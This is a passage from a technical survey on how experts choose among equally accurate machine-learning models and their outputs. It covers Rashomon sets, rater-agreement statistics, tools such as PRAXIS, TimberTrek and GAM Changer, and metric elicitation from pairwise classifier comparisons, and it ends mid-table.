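# Eliciting expert preferences over candidate models and their outputs

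## What is asked of the expert, and how agreement is measured

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they prefer, usually by fitting a statistical model to their answers. In machine learning, the person asked is often an expert in the field where a system will be used, such as a physician, who chooses either between trained models or between their outputs. Developers turn to experts when several candidate models score equally well on the test data, or when several answers to the same request all look acceptable.

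Hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis (HLH) is a rare syndrome of extreme inflammation that kills almost everyone who goes untreated. In *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) trained a range of models on 19 variables from 101 adult patients to predict who would be alive six months after diagnosis. Their best model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), had an AUC of 0.81, where AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen survivor as more likely to survive than a randomly chosen patient who died. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Five more forests and four gradient boosting models, which build each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, scored above 0.77. A gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, because only some of the 101 patients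 could be used for testing.

The models differ in how they use the blood tests. The three that Kobylińska and colleagues examined in detail all predict worse survival at very low platelet counts, where bleeding is a danger. Above that range, the best forest's predictions soon level off, while the two boosting models keep distinguishing between patients. The boosting models also predict 70–80% survival for patients with a normal clotting time and below 60% once clotting takes longer than about 40 seconds. Kobylińska and colleagues think the boosting models handle clotting better, because slow clotting may mean a higher risk of fatal bleeding. The forest still has the higher AUC, so AUC is not much help to a physician choosing between the models.

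### Why accuracy cannot choose

The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give plausible but incompatible accounts of one killing. His example was a linear regression on five of 30 variables. There are 142,506 ways to pick the five, and several of the resulting models fit almost equally well.

The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Take a class of models F, a loss L that measures how badly a model predicts, and the best model in the class, f*. For a small margin ε, the set is

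R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The set holds every model whose loss is within ε of the best model's loss. The benchmark can also be another model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, suggest a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries. The set then holds every model that is at most slightly worse than current practice.

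Someone also has to choose ε. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) advises making it as large as possible, to leave more models to choose from, while keeping it small enough that the extra loss has little practical significance. How much loss is insignificant depends on the application (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, 2026), so choosing ε requires a judgement about what matters before any expert has looked at a model.

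The models in the set are tied by construction, up to ε, and there is decent evidence against breaking the tie by taking the top scorer. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of a neural network for each of 20 combinations of medical imaging dataset and network design. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. A significance test could distinguish only two of these 1,000 models from the best in their group, and models that did well on the validation data often did poorly on the test data. (A failed significance test is weak evidence of equality. Accuracy in one group varied by as much as 16%, and a test would miss a difference that large only if there were few test images.) The copies still disagreed about individual patients, on 1.2% of images in one blood-cell group and on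 50% in one breast-ultrasound group.

The choice between models can matter even if they are equally good on average. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reject, for most real problems, the premises of the standard argument for choosing at random. That argument assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data and that the data need no repair, in which case equally complex models in the set should all do equally well on new cases. On a dataset of loan defaults, they compared seven kinds of model with test accuracies between 70% and 74%. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of an additive model by 1%. If the agency behind that estimate changed its method, the boosted trees would perform much worse, while the additive model would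 hardly be affected. A credit analyst might well know about such a change, which the test data don't show.

Some evidence suggests that outside knowledge of this kind improves predictions. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, built an algorithm that produces many equally accurate risk scores for intensive care, so that physicians can choose among them. When they used medical knowledge to require that predicted risk only rise or only fall as certain variables increased, the scores became more accurate on a separate database from other hospitals. Because this knowledge was built in as a constraint, the result doesn't show whether physicians would do as well by choosing from a finished list with the existing interactive tools.

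### Judging a model and judging an output

The physician in the HLH case judges a whole model, including its form (which variables it uses, in what direction, and whether a nurse could add up the score by hand) and its error profile. Suppose two screening models each make 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients. The first misses 80 sick people and raises 20 false alarms, and the second misses 20 and raises 80. Both are 90% accurate, but hardly any physician would be indifferent between them. The confusion matrix, a table of a classifier's true and false positives and negatives, shows the difference.

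With language models, the expert more often judges a single output, such as one answer to a patient or one radiology report. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four language models had written to invented mental-health prompts. Without knowing which model had written each response, they scored it from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the likelihood of harm.

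An output is easier to judge than a model in that the expert can simply read it, but it shows how the model handles only one case. Getting from preferences over outputs to a preference over models requires choosing which prompts to include and how to pool the expert judgments, and those choices can change which model ranks higher. The expert may also lack context they would normally have on the job. A psychiatrist in a clinic can draw on a patient's history and body language, while the raters in this study had a few paragraphs of text.

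How a preference is used determines which flaws in it are serious. If a hospital uses it to select one model, an odd judgement leads at worst to one bad purchase. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback collect pairwise comparisons, in which experts choose the better of two outputs. They train a reward model to predict the winners, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An expert's quirk can then spread to answers that no expert saw. When scores are used to rank systems against each other, a rater who is harsh on every system does little damage because the harshness cancels out, but the same rater does a lot of damage if the scores feed a safety filter with a fixed cut-off.

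### Consistency, agreement and validity

Self-consistency is how often one person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same answer to the same question. Validity is whether a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. People confuse these three, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

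In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 for boundaries and disclaimers. Rater C explained in an interview that a high score required the response to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4. The scores and the interview suggest that Rater C applied a consistent standard, despite almost no agreement between the raters. Having Rater C score the same responses again would test that consistency directly.

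That second asking is worth the expense, because inconsistency and disagreement are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose that on a given pair of answers one expert picks the first with probability p and another picks it with probability q, each deciding afresh every time. A little algebra shows that

chance they agree = average of their two self-consistencies − (p − q)².

Two experts cannot agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves when they repeat a comparison. If both have the same preferences and follow them 80% of the time, they agree on only 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²). A low agreement rate alone can therefore mean either that the experts have different preferences or that they share the same ones but apply them inconsistently.

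It is easy to find models that agree with each other but are wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues, for example, found images that the copies of a network consistently misclassified. Experts with the same training can also share a mistake. The psychiatrists' ratings may have a different validity problem, because severity of harm and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91. The worst responses may also have been the most likely to cause harm, but Jafari and colleagues suspect that the raters formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both ratings. If so, the likelihood rating does not measure likelihood, even if it is repeatable.

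Scores can also be valid when raters disagree. If Rater C's standard is the right one, Rater C's scores are valid, but no agreement statistic will show this. For HLH, researchers can check validity by counting the patients who are still alive after six months. There is no comparable outcome for an answer to an invented suicidal user, which is a large part of why researchers use agreement as a substitute for validity.

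### The agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes it as widely used for comparing language-model judges with human judges, but objects that it includes agreement by luck. Two raters who choose between two options by flipping coins will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each answer, then

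κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative below that.

If two experts agree on 71% of two-way choices and each picks each option half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42. If they still agree on 71% but both pick the longer answer 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa drops to (0.71 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.09. Raw agreement of 71% can therefore reflect a fair amount of shared judgement or almost none. Even a kappa of 0.42 does not show why the experts disagree, since two experts with identical taste would also agree 71% of the time if each independently departed from it in about 18% of choices.

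For scores on a scale, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The single-rater version measures the reliability of one expert's score, and the average version measures the reliability of the mean of k experts' scores. If the first is r, the second is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is larger whenever r lies between 0 and 1. The psychiatrists' pooled ratings had an ICC of 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three. The second number is higher only because it describes an average, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the report names the version. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that an ordinary correlation is no substitute, because two raters can correlate perfectly while one always scores a point lower.

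Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. If raters disagree by an amount D_o, and chance alone would make them disagree by D_e, alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e. It works for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. It also falls when raters use different parts of the scale. On the boundaries factor, where Rater C almost always gave a 2, the single-rater ICC was 0.09 and alpha was −0.20.

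For two raters who assign categories, with no missing data, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa only when the raters use each category at similar rates. James writes that the two measures are equivalent in this setting, but they can differ widely. If one rater always answers 2 and the other always answers 4, kappa is 0, because the expected and observed agreement are both zero. Alpha is near −1, because its expected agreement is calculated from the two raters' pooled answers and is about one half.

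The verbal labels for these numbers are conventions. A kappa of 0.42 usually counts as "moderate", an ICC below 0.40 as "poor", and an alpha below 0.67 as too low to draw conclusions from. James notes that the thresholds for kappa are not universally accepted. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting more than one statistic, since no single statistic captures the quality of a set of ratings.

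## Letting an expert search a set of equally accurate models

When many models fit the data about equally well, a developer can give the expert all of them to choose from. An algorithm first computes or approximates this collection, called the Rashomon set. Software then displays a summary of the set, and the expert filters the models or edits one until they have an acceptable model.

The usual procedure is slower than searching a set of models. A developer trains one model, and the expert finds a fault in it. The developer adds a constraint to address the fault and trains again, and the expert finds another fault. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. Zhong, Chen and colleagues add in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) that domain experts often can't fully articulate the constraints their problem requires, so asking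 for a complete list at the start doesn't help.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, recount a well-known case in which models trained on hospital records predicted that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because asthmatic patients got care earlier and so did better. A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions might turn away people who needed that care. A physician who sees the asthma term will object at once, but few would think to rule it out in a specification beforehand, along with every other implausible pattern a model might contain. With a finished set of models, the physician can apply a new objection by searching the set again, without retraining.

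### Enumerating the good trees

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and makes one prediction at each end point, or leaf. A sparse tree has few leaves, so an expert can read all of it. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) scores a tree by its number of errors plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree up to a chosen depth whose score is within, say, 3% of the lowest.

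With 20 yes-or-no features there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4, too many to check one by one. TreeFARMS, published in 2022, was the first algorithm to find the whole set of equally accurate trees. TreeFARMS and a later exact algorithm, SORTeD, avoid checking most trees by ruling out large families of them at once, but the time and memory they need still grow exponentially with the depth and the number of features.

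PRAXIS saves time by giving up the guarantee of finding every qualifying tree. Suppose a tree's score, which counts errors and leaf penalties, may be at most 103. For each possible first question, PRAXIS quickly builds a decent tree on each of the two resulting groups of cases. If these score 50 and 60, the total of 110 is over the limit and PRAXIS drops the question. If they score 45 and 52, it keeps the question and searches the left group for all trees scoring up to 51, which is 103 minus the right-hand tree's 52. If that search finds a tree scoring 43, the limit for the right group becomes 60. If PRAXIS then finds a right-hand tree scoring below 52, it raises the left-hand limit and searches the left group again. It repeats the whole process inside each group.

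Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within budget, but it can miss other trees within budget because the quick tree is only an estimate. For example, if PRAXIS drops a question because its quick tree scores 110, that question might still have allowed a tree that scores 102.

Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with both exact algorithms and with RESPLIT, an earlier approximation, on trees of depth 5. Four of their datasets show the range of results:

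| Dataset (rows; features) | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (4,966; 44) | 0.09 s, 130 MB | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 164 MB | 12 s, 160 MB |
| Churn (5,000; 472) | 35 s, 279 MB | unfinished | 34 h, 22 GB | 43 min, 2.8 GB |
| Christine (5,418; 231) | 16 min, 10.4 GB | unfinished | 11 h, 12.7 GB | 3.5 h, 3.1 GB |
| Higgs (11 million; 84) | 40 min, 21.5 GB | unfinished | unfinished | unfinished |

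"Unfinished" means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB. PRAXIS was much faster on all four, though on Christine it used over three times as much memory as RESPLIT.

Heile and colleagues measured how many trees PRAXIS misses on 22 datasets for which they had the exact set. They ran it on five resampled versions of each dataset, under two leaf penalties. Its average recall, the share of the exact set that it found, was never below 98.4%. With the larger penalty, it found essentially the whole set on 20 of the 22 datasets. Nobody can measure recall on Higgs, because no exact algorithm finished there.

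Missing 1 or 2% of the good trees hardly matters to an expert who is browsing. It matters more when the expert asks whether any good tree leaves out a certain variable. If an exact search finds no such tree, none exists at that depth and margin, whereas PRAXIS may have missed the only one. Even the exact answer depends on how the developer turned continuous variables into yes-or-no questions. If the developer's only cut-offs for age were 60 and 70, a physician will not find a tree that splits patients at 65.

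### Approximating the good additive models

An additive model has one curve for each variable and adds up the heights of the curves to get a risk score. Zhong and colleagues use curves made of flat steps, so the model is a list of step heights, ω. Because the heights vary continuously, the set of equally accurate models is infinite and no algorithm can list its members, so Zhong and colleagues describe the set's shape instead.

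They first fix where the steps begin and end. The loss L is then a convex function of the heights, with a single lowest point ω*. Near that point,

L(ω) ≈ L(ω*) + ½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*),

where the matrix H records how quickly the loss rises in each direction. If θ is the largest acceptable loss, the good models are roughly those for which

½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*) ≤ θ − L(ω*).

This is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as there are steps. It is longest in the directions where the data constrain the model least. The approximation is less accurate farther from ω*, so Zhong and colleagues use it only as a starting point. They then adjust the centre and shape to make the ellipsoid as large as possible, with a heavy penalty whenever a model sampled from it has a loss above θ.

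That takes 300 to 1,100 seconds for one arrangement of steps. Merging two neighbouring steps into a simpler arrangement sets their heights equal, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The slice is itself an ellipsoid, and a formula gives it in under a thousandth of a second.

Zhong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a diabetes dataset, accepting any model whose loss is within 1% of the minimum. In their starting model, the curve for blood pressure jumps at a reading of about 60. Suppose a user thinks the curve should never rise. Among the models that meet this constraint, the computer finds the one closest to the centre of the ellipsoid and confirms that it lies inside. The search takes 0.04 seconds. In the new curve, the step to the left of the jump has moved up, which removes the jump.

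Another user might draw the exact curve they want, with the left step raised to remove the jump. That curve lies outside the set, so the computer returns the nearest model inside it, in 0.0024 seconds. A small jump remains at 60, and the user learns that removing it would reduce accuracy by more than the margin allows. Retraining with a constraint could also have produced a falling curve, but the user would have had to wait for retraining after each new request.

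These methods cover models that people can read, such as trees, additive models and the risk scores that Zhu and colleagues built for intensive care. Computing the Rashomon set exactly is generally intractable for neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore uses an "empirical Rashomon set", which contains only the good models that the chosen training procedures reached. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes its method as the first to approximate the set for image models. The method uses networks designed to be interpretable.

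### What the expert does on the screen

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is a viewer for sets of decision trees. Its overview is a disc of concentric rings. The inner ring shows the first question in each tree, the next ring shows the questions that follow, and so on outwards. A question's segment is larger if more trees continue from it, and clicking on the segment hides the trees that don't. The user can also filter by accuracy, depth or the variables used, open several trees side by side, and bookmark one with a comment explaining the choice.

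The example in *TimberTrek* follows Mei, an invented data scientist who wants a model to inform bail decisions. She loads 1,365 decision trees that predict reoffending, all with a training loss within 5% of the best. More than half split first on prior crimes, and a filter shows that all of them use that variable. Mei does not want to use age or sex, and 33 trees use neither. She looks through those and picks one simple enough to memorise.

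GAM Changer, the tool from *Interpretability, Then What?*, lets a user edit a single trained additive model by hand, although Rudin and colleagues list it among the tools for exploring a Rashomon set. The user selects part of a curve and drags it, flattens it, or makes it only rise or only fall. The program recalculates accuracy after every edit, for all patients or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows which other characteristics the affected patients share, keeps a history of reversible edits, and requires the user to confirm each edit before saving.

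A physician on the research team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The model predicted a higher risk at a body temperature of 96°F than at 95°F. The team knew of no physiological reason for this, so the physician smoothed out the peak. Predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had delayed treating these children while waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip to keep the model from underestimating these children's risk, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

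Zhong and colleagues point out that a model edited in GAM Changer may no longer perform well. The user can see a drop in accuracy on the display, but nothing forces the edited model to stay in the Rashomon set. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that after each edit the computer finds the nearest good model.

The evidence that these methods lead to better choices comes from demonstrations and small case studies. Mei and the users who dislike the jump in the blood-pressure curve are fictional. The physicians who edited the sepsis model and a pneumonia model were on the team that built the tool. The seven data scientists who evaluated GAM Changer found it easy to use and suited to their work, but that is little evidence that their edits were right. A proper test would randomly assign specialists either to search a set or to accept the top-scoring model, then compare the chosen models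 on patients from another hospital.

### Showing only the disputed cases

An expert can also help choose between two classifiers without inspecting either, by judging only the cases on which they disagree. Cases on which they agree can't show which is more accurate. If the classifiers disagree on a share d of all cases, and the second is right on a share q of those, then the second's accuracy minus the first's is d(2q − 1).

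Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, used this approach at a large technology company that had two candidate filters for stopping its question-answering assistant from responding to controversial questions. On 7,795 questions that people had written for an earlier study, Model 1 flagged 87 and Model 2 flagged 1,052. Model 2 alone flagged 988 questions, and Model 1 alone flagged 23. The models agreed on 87% of the questions, mostly because both let most questions through, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

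Kraus and Kroll drew 50 of the disputed questions and recruited people online to judge them. To resemble the assistant's users, participants had to be fluent English speakers with a degree, aged 21 to 80, from six countries. The 80 who passed an attention check each saw ten questions and said yes, maybe or no to whether answering each one required a personal opinion or a value judgement. Agreement between participants was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but the average rating for most questions was nearer to yes than to no, and Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter Model 2.

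The low alpha is less of a problem than it seems, because each question's score averages about 16 people. If we take alpha as a rough estimate of one person's reliability, the averaging formula for the ICC gives a reliability of about 0.8 for the mean. The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Only Model 2 had flagged the 50 questions participants saw, and they saw none of the 23 that only Model 1 had flagged. Because there were so few of these, including them would probably not have reversed the result.

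More importantly, participants judged whether a question called for an opinion, not whether the assistant should refuse to answer it. An employee might agree that "What makes a good manager?" is a matter of opinion and still want an answer. Kraus and Kroll wanted to avoid blocking legitimate questions, but their survey did not measure how much users would mind if that happened. The judges were also users, not specialists. That suits a filter that affects users, but the study doesn't show how well the method works with experts.

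The idea extends to large sets of models. In *query by committee*, a method for choosing which cases to label, many models vote on each case and a person labels those where the vote is most evenly split. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) let only near-optimal trees vote, since a bad tree may disagree with the others just because it is bad. They report accuracy gains of up to 20% over standard approaches on five benchmark datasets. Those gains come from better labels, and it is untested whether the same cases would reveal an expert's preferences.

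Disputed cases are most useful when the judge's opinion is the standard, as with the filter. A physician shown two predictions for the same patient doesn't know whether the patient will die, so recorded outcomes would be a better standard. Disputed cases also don't reveal flaws that all the candidates share. If every model treats asthma as protective, the models may never disagree about asthmatic patients, but anyone looking at the asthma term would see the problem.

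### Choosing the model that confirms a belief

An expert who can choose among thousands of models may pick the one that matches what they already think. The model's accuracy then seems to support the belief, although models that contradict it are just as accurate. Kobylińska and colleagues favoured the models whose clotting curve made medical sense to them, and the physician who flattened the fever dip relied on a theory about delayed treatment. Both judgements are plausible, but nobody has tested either one on new patients.

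One reply is that the set limits how far an expert's beliefs can affect the choice of model. All of Mei's 1,365 trees use prior crimes, so nobody can choose one that leaves them out. For the diabetes data, Zhong and colleagues calculated the minimum and maximum weight each variable gets across the good additive models. Even the minimum for glucose was large, so an expert who thinks glucose is unimportant will find no good model that gives it little weight.

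This protection is weak for rare cases. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, Zhong and colleagues found a deep dip in the curve for a measure of lung function. The dip appeared in 7,012 of the 10,000 good models they sampled, but in some of the others the curve jumped up at the same point. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that range, so a model could predict almost anything there without noticeably affecting the total loss. The accuracy requirement therefore does almost nothing to check an expert's belief about such patients, and rare patients are often the ones for whom a hospital wants expert knowledge.

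Sampling at least shows the expert that different models fit the data equally well, which they wouldn't see from a single model. TimberTrek and GAM Changer also store the expert's written reasons with a choice, so someone else can challenge it later. The expert can still choose badly. A better safeguard is to test the chosen model on data from elsewhere, as Zhu and colleagues did with their constrained risk scores. Even this helps little with very rare kinds of patient unless the new dataset is much larger.

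The expert's belief may be correct. Physicians knew why asthmatic patients survived, which the hospital records did not show, and a rule against choosing a model by prior belief would keep them from using that knowledge.

### Sets too large to survey

Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems* that exploring the outputs of every model in a set can be daunting even for experts. On two of the larger datasets, PRAXIS found over a million trees better than the best one from RESPLIT. Sets of additive models can be even harder to explore. If a model has 10 variables and 50 steps, there are about 848 million ways to merge the steps down to 40, and each may have its own ellipsoid of good models. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave open how a person might comprehend so many models.

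Rudin and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if the models are organised effectively. They cite no experiment for this, and *VAR* (2025) reports only a handful of tools for exploring Rashomon sets visually.

Some of the set's size comes from duplicates. Two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and sort every case into the same groups. Nguyen and colleagues collect trees that classify cases in the same way and keep one from each group. Duplicates also affect how to read TimberTrek's disc, whose segments grow with the number of trees. More trees can produce a complicated grouping than a simple one, so a large segment may partly reflect duplicates. Mei can more safely infer that prior crimes matter most from the filter, which found no tree without them, than from the segment's size.

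Filtering shrinks a set quickly, as it did from 1,365 trees to 33. An expert who couldn't state a requirement in advance can state it after seeing a model that violates it, and then use it as a filter. For example, someone who sees that a tree uses sex as a variable can filter out every other tree that does. The expert needs only one acceptable model and can stop after finding it, but the choice then depends partly on which models the software showed first.

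### Choosing without a stated aim

Experts who browse until they are satisfied may miss large improvements. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) measures how large these can be for fairness between groups by comparing the fairest model in a set with models drawn at random. The random draws represent the choices of a developer who looks only at accuracy.

One method defines a model as a list of yes-or-no predictions, one per person, and starts from the most accurate list. If someone has probability p of repaying a loan, reversing that person's prediction lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2p − 1|. For p = 0.52 the reduction is 0.04, so reversing 25 such predictions adds one expected error. To close a gap between two groups' approval rates, the algorithm reverses the least certain predictions first. It approves borderline members of the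 group with the lower approval rate and rejects borderline members of the other until the gap closes or accuracy has fallen by the maximum allowed.

On two of three standard datasets, one on German credit and one on health, this removed the gap entirely while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the third, a census dataset, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Random models were far less fair than the fairest one. Drawing many and keeping the fairest helped in some cases. On the German data, with a margin of two points, the fairest of 40 random models would have a gap about 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. On the health data, random draws from the full set helped little, though draws restricted to linear models did better.

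These figures probably overstate what an expert could find in TimberTrek. Dai and colleagues allow any list of predictions, including lists that treat two nearly identical applicants differently, but a tree with seven leaves can't reverse the predictions for 25 hand-picked people. Their algorithm also uses each person's group membership directly, and legal scholars disagree about when that is allowed. *Allocation Multiplicity (2025)* cites earlier work showing that a model that discriminates less in one population may not do so in another. Dai and colleagues found that their result carried over to unseen records, but they checked this on only one dataset, with new records from the same source.

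The objection still applies to Mei. She removed age and sex but never measured how the remaining 33 trees treated men and women. A tree that doesn't use sex can still produce a large gap between them if it relies on something that differs between the sexes, such as the number of prior crimes. A simple loop can measure the gap for every tree, so she could have ranked all 1,365 by it and then used her own judgement on the best few. She would still have had to decide which gap to measure and how much accuracy to give up to narrow it.

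## Inferring an expert's trade-offs from comparisons of classifiers

A physician choosing between two cancer tests knows that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but may not know whether it is five times worse or fifty. Mei's trade-off between accuracy and fairness is just as hard to quantify. Metric elicitation estimates such numbers from an expert's choices between classifiers, so the expert never has to state them.

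Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues introduced this method in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2019). They assume that the expert has a hidden metric, a formula that turns any confusion matrix into a score. Each question shows two confusion matrices, and the expert's preference reveals which one scores higher. A program uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The researchers ask for comparisons because people are often inaccurate when rating things on an absolute scale.

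### From a weight to a threshold

The simplest hidden metric for a cancer test is

a·TN + (1 − a)·TP.

Here TP is the share of all patients who have cancer and are flagged by the classifier, TN is the share who are healthy and are cleared, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out false positives and false negatives because the numbers of healthy patients and patients with cancer are fixed, so TN and TP already determine them. It needs only one weight because multiplying the weights on TP and TN by ten would not change which classifier scores higher. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) makes the same point about medical costs, where usually only the relative cost of the two errors matters.

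Suppose a patient has probability η of having cancer. Flagging this patient adds (1 − a)η to the expected score, and clearing them adds a(1 − η). Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − a)η ≥ a(1 − η), which simplifies to η ≥ a.

The total score is a sum over patients, so the best classifier flags every patient whose probability of cancer is at least a. The best threshold therefore equals the weight a, so a program that finds the expert's preferred threshold has also found the weight.

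Clinical researchers often go the other way and derive a threshold from the relative weights of the two errors. In most of the examples in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), a false negative counts five times as much as a false positive, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. For deaths in intensive care the ratio is ten, and the threshold drops to 1/11. The researchers set both ratios themselves, whereas metric elicitation would get them from a physician.

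The conversion from threshold to weight is reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If 25% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 14% risk actually have cancer, an expert who prefers a 14% threshold is accepting about three false alarms to detect one more cancer, although the formula gives six. The guarantees in the 2019 paper assume that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow.

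### Halving the interval

If an expert's metric has the form above, their liking for a threshold increases as the threshold rises to a, then decreases beyond it. Hiranandani and colleagues use this to find the peak. The program starts with five evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1 inclusive. It applies each to the same risk model, works out the five confusion matrices, and asks the expert to compare each neighbouring pair, which takes four questions. The answers show which half of the interval (left, middle or right) contains the peak, and the program repeats the process there.

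The table follows an expert whose weight is about 0.14. The preferred threshold is the one that beats its neighbours.

| Round | Thresholds compared | Preferred | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0.063, 0.125, 0.188, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 to 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.063, 0.094, 0.125, 0.156, 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.094 to 0.156 |
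| 5 | 0.094, 0.109, 0.125, 0.141, 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.125 to 0.156 |

The search stops once the interval is no wider than the tolerance of 0.05. Five halvings narrow the interval from 1 to about 0.031, so the expert answers at most 20 questions. The estimate is the midpoint of the final interval, 0.141.

Each extra round doubles the precision, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do better, up to a constant factor. The outer comparisons in each round help only when the expert's answers conflict. If they never do, the two inner comparisons are enough to locate the peak, and asking only those would halve the number of questions to ten.

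### What wrong answers do

Hiranandani and colleagues allow for mistakes, but only on close calls. The expert may answer wrongly when the two scores differ by less than some amount ε_Ω, and must answer correctly otherwise. Under this assumption the error in each elicited weight is at most

√2·ε + (2/k₀)·√(2k₁·ε_Ω),

where k₀ and k₁ are lower and upper bounds on how densely patients' risks are packed near the best threshold. (The 2019 version of the search writes the two weights as the cosine and sine of an angle, so ε is an angle.) More questions shrink the first term but leave the second alone. Because of the square root, an expert has to become four times as discerning to halve the second term.

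The bound also gets worse when few patients lie near the threshold, since k₀ is then small. Two thresholds give different confusion matrices only if some patient's risk falls between them. By round 5 the neighbouring thresholds are 0.016 apart, and a test set of a few hundred patients may have nobody in a band that narrow. The expert would then be choosing between two identical tables. Hiranandani and colleagues note that small samples can produce out-of-order answers even when the expert's metric is well behaved.

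A mistake on an easy question can do more damage. Suppose the expert in the table mistakenly prefers 0.5 to 0.25 in round 1. The program then keeps the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 and never searches below 0.25 again. However carefully the expert answers afterwards, the estimated value of a true positive will be less than three times that of a true negative, when it should be six times. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how often experts give unstable answers, but the theory assumes that they never make mistakes on easy questions, which are the most harmful kind.

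### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) describe *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* as the first attempt to run the method with real people. They took a breast cancer dataset of 699 cases, trained a logistic regression on half of it, and calculated its confusion matrices at different thresholds on the other half. A web page showed two matrices side by side, each as a flow chart and a bar chart, with numbers out of 100 patients. The button under each was labelled "I prefer this one".

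Ten people took part over video calls. They were 25 to 28 years old and well educated, and three had PhDs. Five had no knowledge of healthcare, two had some, and three didn't say. They first answered practice questions about the charts, then went through the search with a tolerance of 0.05. After that, the page switched without notice to 15 random comparisons, which tested whether the elicited metric could predict their choices.

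| Weight on TN | Value of a true positive relative to a true negative | People | Correct predictions out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 13, 15 |
| 0.125 | 7 | 3 | 13, 14, 14 |
| 0.141 | 6 | 3 | 13, 15, 15 |
| 0.328 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 13 |

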